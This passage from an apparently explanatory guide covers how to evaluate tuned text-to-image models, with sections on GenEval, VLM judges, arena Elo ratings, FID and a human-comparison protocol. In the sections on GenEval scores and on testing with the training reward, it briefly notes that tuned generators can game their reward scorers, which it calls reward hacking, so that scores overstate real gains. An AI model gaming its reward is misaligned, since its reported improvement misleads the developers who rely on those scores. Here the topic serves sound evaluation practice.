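|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
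| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The detector was about right for the old models and far too strict for the new ones. It also ranked Gemini behind BAGEL and Qwen-Image, although people ranked Gemini first. Its training photographs usually show dining tables with chairs or people around them, and it labeled one generated table as a bench. The position rule fails on "a suitcase under a table" because the objects' bounding boxes overlap even when the picture is right.

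Gemini scored 96.7% in human evaluation when a language model had expanded the prompts, which leaves little room to rank good generators. *EPIC* (2026) also supports this conclusion, reporting that GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 images correct after GenEval had failed them, though this check relied on another model rather than people.

Yet published GenEval scores keep rising. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 without training the generator, and DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 with GenEval among its rewards. Since the detector rejects many correct images from untuned models, a model trained on its output has probably learned in part to draw objects in ways the detector recognizes. A sharp fall in GenEval after tuning is still a useful warning, but a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is weak evidence of improvement.

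### GenEval 2

The replacement has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. In the human study, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts did best, with 85.3% of atoms correct but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of this gap is simple accumulation of errors. If each atom were right independently with probability 0.853, the share of fully correct prompts would be

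$$\frac18\sum_{k=3}^{10} 0.853^{\,k} \approx 0.38 .$$

For automatic scoring, Kamath and colleagues ask a VLM one question per atom and record the probability $p_i$ it gives to the right answer. They call the method Soft-TIFA and average the probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac1N\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_i p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

AM estimates the share of correct atoms. GM falls more when a single atom fails, so it tracks whether the whole image is correct. A correct image gets a higher GM than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, an older method that asks one question about the whole prompt.

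However, GM can stay high on a long prompt even when the image gets one atom wrong. If nine atoms score 0.98 and one scores 0.02, the image is wrong but GM is still 0.66. This may be one reason why Gemini's GM was 44.6 when people found only 31.0% of its images fully correct. GM is good for comparing models but isn't a percentage of correct images.

VLM judges also become less reliable as generators change. VQAScore matched human ratings less closely on generators released after the VLM it used. Asking the VLM about one small part of the prompt at a time reduced this problem, but developers should still have people check a sample of the VLM's judgments for each new generator.

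### Long prompts, lettering and world knowledge

Other tests cover what GenEval's short templates leave out. DPG-Bench uses long, dense descriptions, and CVTG-2K tests lettering. OneIG-Bench covers general objects, portraits, styles, lettering, and knowledge and reasoning. WISE tests world knowledge, which matters when a prompt describes its subject indirectly, such as "the animal on Australia's coat of arms that hops".

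The total score on a broad benchmark can rise even when one of its component scores falls. With its rewriter, ERNIE-Image-Turbo scored higher on OneIG overall but lower on prompt adherence, so the separate scores are more informative. The scoring can also be wrong. *DynEval* (2026) shows images whose content DPG-Bench scores incorrectly, but these are selected examples from a paper that promotes a rival evaluator.

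WISE uses GPT-4o as its judge. Kamath and colleagues warn that OpenAI can change or withdraw that model, which makes old results hard to reproduce, and they recommend open VLMs instead. A knowledge test should also run with the prompt rewriter on and off, since the rewriter may supply the answer before the generator receives the prompt.

### Learned judges

Preference scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2 are quick to run, but their units mean little to a reader. A difference between average scores is therefore harder to interpret than the share of prompts on which the tuned model's image outscores the base model's. These scorers also miss some faults. HPSv2, for example, did no better than chance at spotting visible defects.

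VLM judges can give more detail. For *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter VLM on labels from artists, at least three of whom scored each image without knowing which generator had made it. The judge rates 1,000 test images per generator on whichever of 56 criteria apply, from lettering to anatomy. A fail counts as 0, a pass as 60 and an excellent result as 100. An image that passes on every criterion therefore gets 60, and fixing a failure adds more than improving a pass to excellent.

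This makes the results easier to interpret than most benchmark scores. The highest score for anatomy was 20.9. Every passing image contributed at least 60, so even the best model passed on at most 35% of the images to which the anatomy criterion applied.

The judge's ranking of 18 generators on Chinese prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with human experts' ranking. Spearman's formula, with $d_i$ as the difference between a generator's two ranks, is

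$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

For $n=18$ and $\rho=0.92$, the squared rank differences add up to about 78, so the judge typically places a generator about two places from its human rank. That is good agreement for scores that range from 48 to 65, but it doesn't establish that the judge can reliably detect a difference of two or three points between a model and its tuned version.

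### Testing on the training reward

A score that served as the training reward is poor evidence of improvement. Suppose an image's reward is $r=q+e$, where $q$ is its quality as people see it and $e$ is the scorer's error. If both vary independently with normal distributions, and tuning favours images only for their reward, then a rise of $\Delta$ in the average reward comes with a rise in quality of

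$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,\Delta .$$

With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. A different scorer with an equally large error, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two errors, would show a gain of

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2+\rho\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,\Delta .$$

At $\rho=0.5$ this is three quarters of $\Delta$, which still overstates the real gain. Using PickScore to test a model trained on HPSv2 has this weakness, because both scorers were trained on similar preference data and use similar networks. Reward hacking further increases the overstatement.

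Bhatnagar found evaluator bias in both directions when he compared one image from a tuned model with the best of 16 from its base model. In his first human check, the tuned model led by 5.5 points. A detector similar to the training reward nearly doubled that lead, because it rejected more of the base model's correct images. A VLM similar to the one used to pick the best of the 16 showed no lead, because it accepted more of the incorrect images that the first VLM had picked.

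The judge used to test an aligned model should come from a different model family than the judge used to train it, and people should check some of its verdicts. *DreamSync* (2023) already used separate judges, training with answers from one question-answering model and testing with another, as well as with people.

A developer's own benchmark raises a similar concern even if its judge played no part in training, because the developer chose the prompts and standards and may have built the model to meet those standards. For instance, several people worked on both *Qwen-Image-Bench* and Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. Li and colleagues also recommend their judge as a signal for optimising generators, but any team that uses it this way will need another judge for its final test.

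In this case, outside evidence supports the ranking. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came fifth of 18 on its developer's benchmark. Among the models also listed on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which uses human votes, the same five ranked highest in the same order in September 2026. This assumes the benchmark's "Seedream 5.0" is the Lite version, the only one available when the benchmark appeared. But voters put Qwen's model level with Seedream 4.0, while the benchmark put it 1.6 points ahead.

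### From blind votes to ratings

The companies Artificial Analysis and Arena run the two main public arenas. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how the Artificial Analysis arena worked when it began. The system gave the same prompt to two randomly chosen models and showed both images to a visitor, who chose the one that fit the prompt better. The first ratings were based on more than 45,000 of these choices, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*.

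Elo ratings turn these choices into one number per model. If model A's rating is $D$ points above model B's, the predicted share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}} .$$

Reinforcement learning added 78 Elo points to Qwen-Image-2.0 for generation, which gives $10^{-0.195}=0.638$ and a win probability of $P=1/1.638=61\%$. It added 93 points for editing, which gives $10^{-0.2325}=0.585$ and 63%. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a reward difference of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

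The original Elo rule, from chess, adjusts ratings after each comparison:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S-P),$$

where $S$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected result. A leaderboard can also fit all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Either way, two models can get comparable ratings without ever meeting, as long as both have met some of the same opponents.

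Only differences between ratings are meaningful. In November 2026, Arena (2026) described the best open model in its art category, Qwen-Image-2.1, as having 86% of the leader's score, which makes the two models sound closer than they are. The gap is about 200 points, so people would choose the leader about three times in four.

### Voters, prompts and uncertainty

Adding the same number to every rating leaves the differences between models unchanged, so the scale can shift between editions. Artificial Analysis gave GPT Image 2 a rating of 1339 in its June 2026 edition and 1171 in September, although the model had not become worse.

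The gaps between models also changed. In June, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with GPT Image 1.5, but in September it was 85 points behind. A change in who votes may be the reason. The September edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* counts votes from a paid panel and public votes from before 2026, and the text-to-image board probably changed in the same way. HiDream's model was also new in June, so its early rating may have been less certain.

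A model's overall score also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons on portraits and 40% on posters. If 80% of the prompts ask for portraits, it wins 64% overall, a rating lead of 100 points. If half do, it wins 55%, a lead of 35 points. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points overall and 91 on lettering, so a user who makes posters would notice more improvement than the overall gain suggests. Developers should check the score for the category closest to their own use.

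Every rating also has a sampling error. If two ratings each have a margin of error of 9 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of $\sqrt{9^2+9^2}\approx 13$ points. When many models have similar ratings, their ranks can be much less certain than the ratings. On LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), the true rank of the model in fifth place could have been anywhere from fourth to tenth.

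### Where the leading models stand

These ratings are from the September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis. The last column applies the Elo formula:

| Model | Rating | Share of comparisons the leader would win |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 ± 9 | – |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1189 ± 9 | 51% |
| GPT Image 2 | 1171 ± 9 | 53% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1153 ± 11 | 56% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1148 ± 10 | 57% |
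| Nano Banana 2 | 1124 ± 8 | 60% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (best open model) | 1035 ± 10 | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 759 ± 10 | 92% |

The two versions of GPT Image 2.5 are effectively tied, and GPT Image 2.6 had joined them by 29 November. In Arena's art category, the scores were 1,422 for 2.5 Sunburst, 1,418 for 2.6 Sunburst, 1,391 for 2.5 Flare and 1,376 for Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7. Arena's ratings are on a different scale from those in the table, so the two aren't comparable.

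Many experiments on tuning use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which loses more than nine in ten comparisons with the leading model (last row of the table). The improvements they find may therefore not carry over to a model that already does most things well.

### Why FID is a poor test of tuning

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real photographs. It uses the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets' feature vectors:

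$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Ghosh and colleagues point out that the FID formula doesn't include the prompt. Shuffling the images so that "a red car" went with a picture of a giraffe would not change the score.

Alignment tuning is also meant to change the statistics that FID compares. Raters may prefer better light and cleaner composition than the average photograph has, and a model that learns this preference produces images that differ more from the photographs. Oversaturated colours also increase the difference, and FID doesn't distinguish such defects from improvements. In the 2023 experiment by Lee, Liu and colleagues, FID got worse although raters found that the tuned model followed prompts better.

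A large increase in FID can still indicate that a model has drifted far. FID is more useful in pretraining, where the aim is to match a collection of images.

### A protocol for comparing a tuned model with its base

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed how researchers had used human raters and found problems with reliability and transparency. A team can avoid many of these problems by writing down its procedure and main measure before it generates any test images, as Bhatnagar did. The steps below suit a team of a few people.

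The evaluation should use about 400 prompts that were not used in training or in choosing a checkpoint. Most should come from likely users. The prompts should also be worded differently from the training prompts, because a model can learn a template.

**Generation.** A fair comparison uses the same starting noise, resolution, number of steps and guidance scale for both models, and at least four images per prompt. It should then be repeated with each model at its own best guidance scale, chosen on separate prompts, because tuning can change how much guidance a model needs. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates the random error of a GenEval 2 score from one image per prompt at 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2 [klein]. Four images per prompt halve these errors, but a difference of less than about 2 points between two versions of Stable Diffusion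 3.5 Medium, or about 3 points between two versions of FLUX.2 [klein], could still be due to chance.

**Automatic judging.** Use a judge from a different family than the training reward, and have people check about 100 of its verdicts on each model. For one image per prompt, count the prompts that only the tuned model gets right, $a$, and those that only the base model gets right, $b$. The gain is clear if

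$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}} > 2 .$$

With $a=60$ and $b=30$, the ratio is 3.2. The 30 prompts with worse results are still worth examining because they may have something in common.

**Diversity.** Compare the average distance or Vendi score on about 50 open-ended prompts, and show people grids of images as well as single ones.

**Human pairs.** Show one image from each model in random left-right order, with the models' names hidden. Ask about adherence, quality and overall preference separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of $p$ at the usual 95% confidence level, a team needs about

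$$n = \left(\frac{0.98+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

pairs, not counting ties:

| True win rate | Elo lead | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 78 | 160 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 53% | 21 | 2,200 |

Each pair should come from a different prompt, because ten votes on the same two images give much less information than one vote on each of ten pairs. Two people should independently judge about 100 of the pairs to show how much the verdicts depend on the rater. The raters should not have worked on the model.

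To check whether tuning has removed abilities, evaluators can list about 200 prompts that the base model handles well, including rare subjects, famous people, plain and unfashionable styles, and prompts in other languages. They should then generate new images with both models, because some of the base model's original successes were luck and reusing those images would be unfair to the tuned model. If the tuned model fails on none of the 200 prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of this kind is probably below 1.5%. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* also uses a VLM to look for visual styles not specified in the prompt, which can reveal, for example, that the tuned model now adds a sunset to every landscape. This stage should also include tests for harmful images, run on the complete system that users will have.
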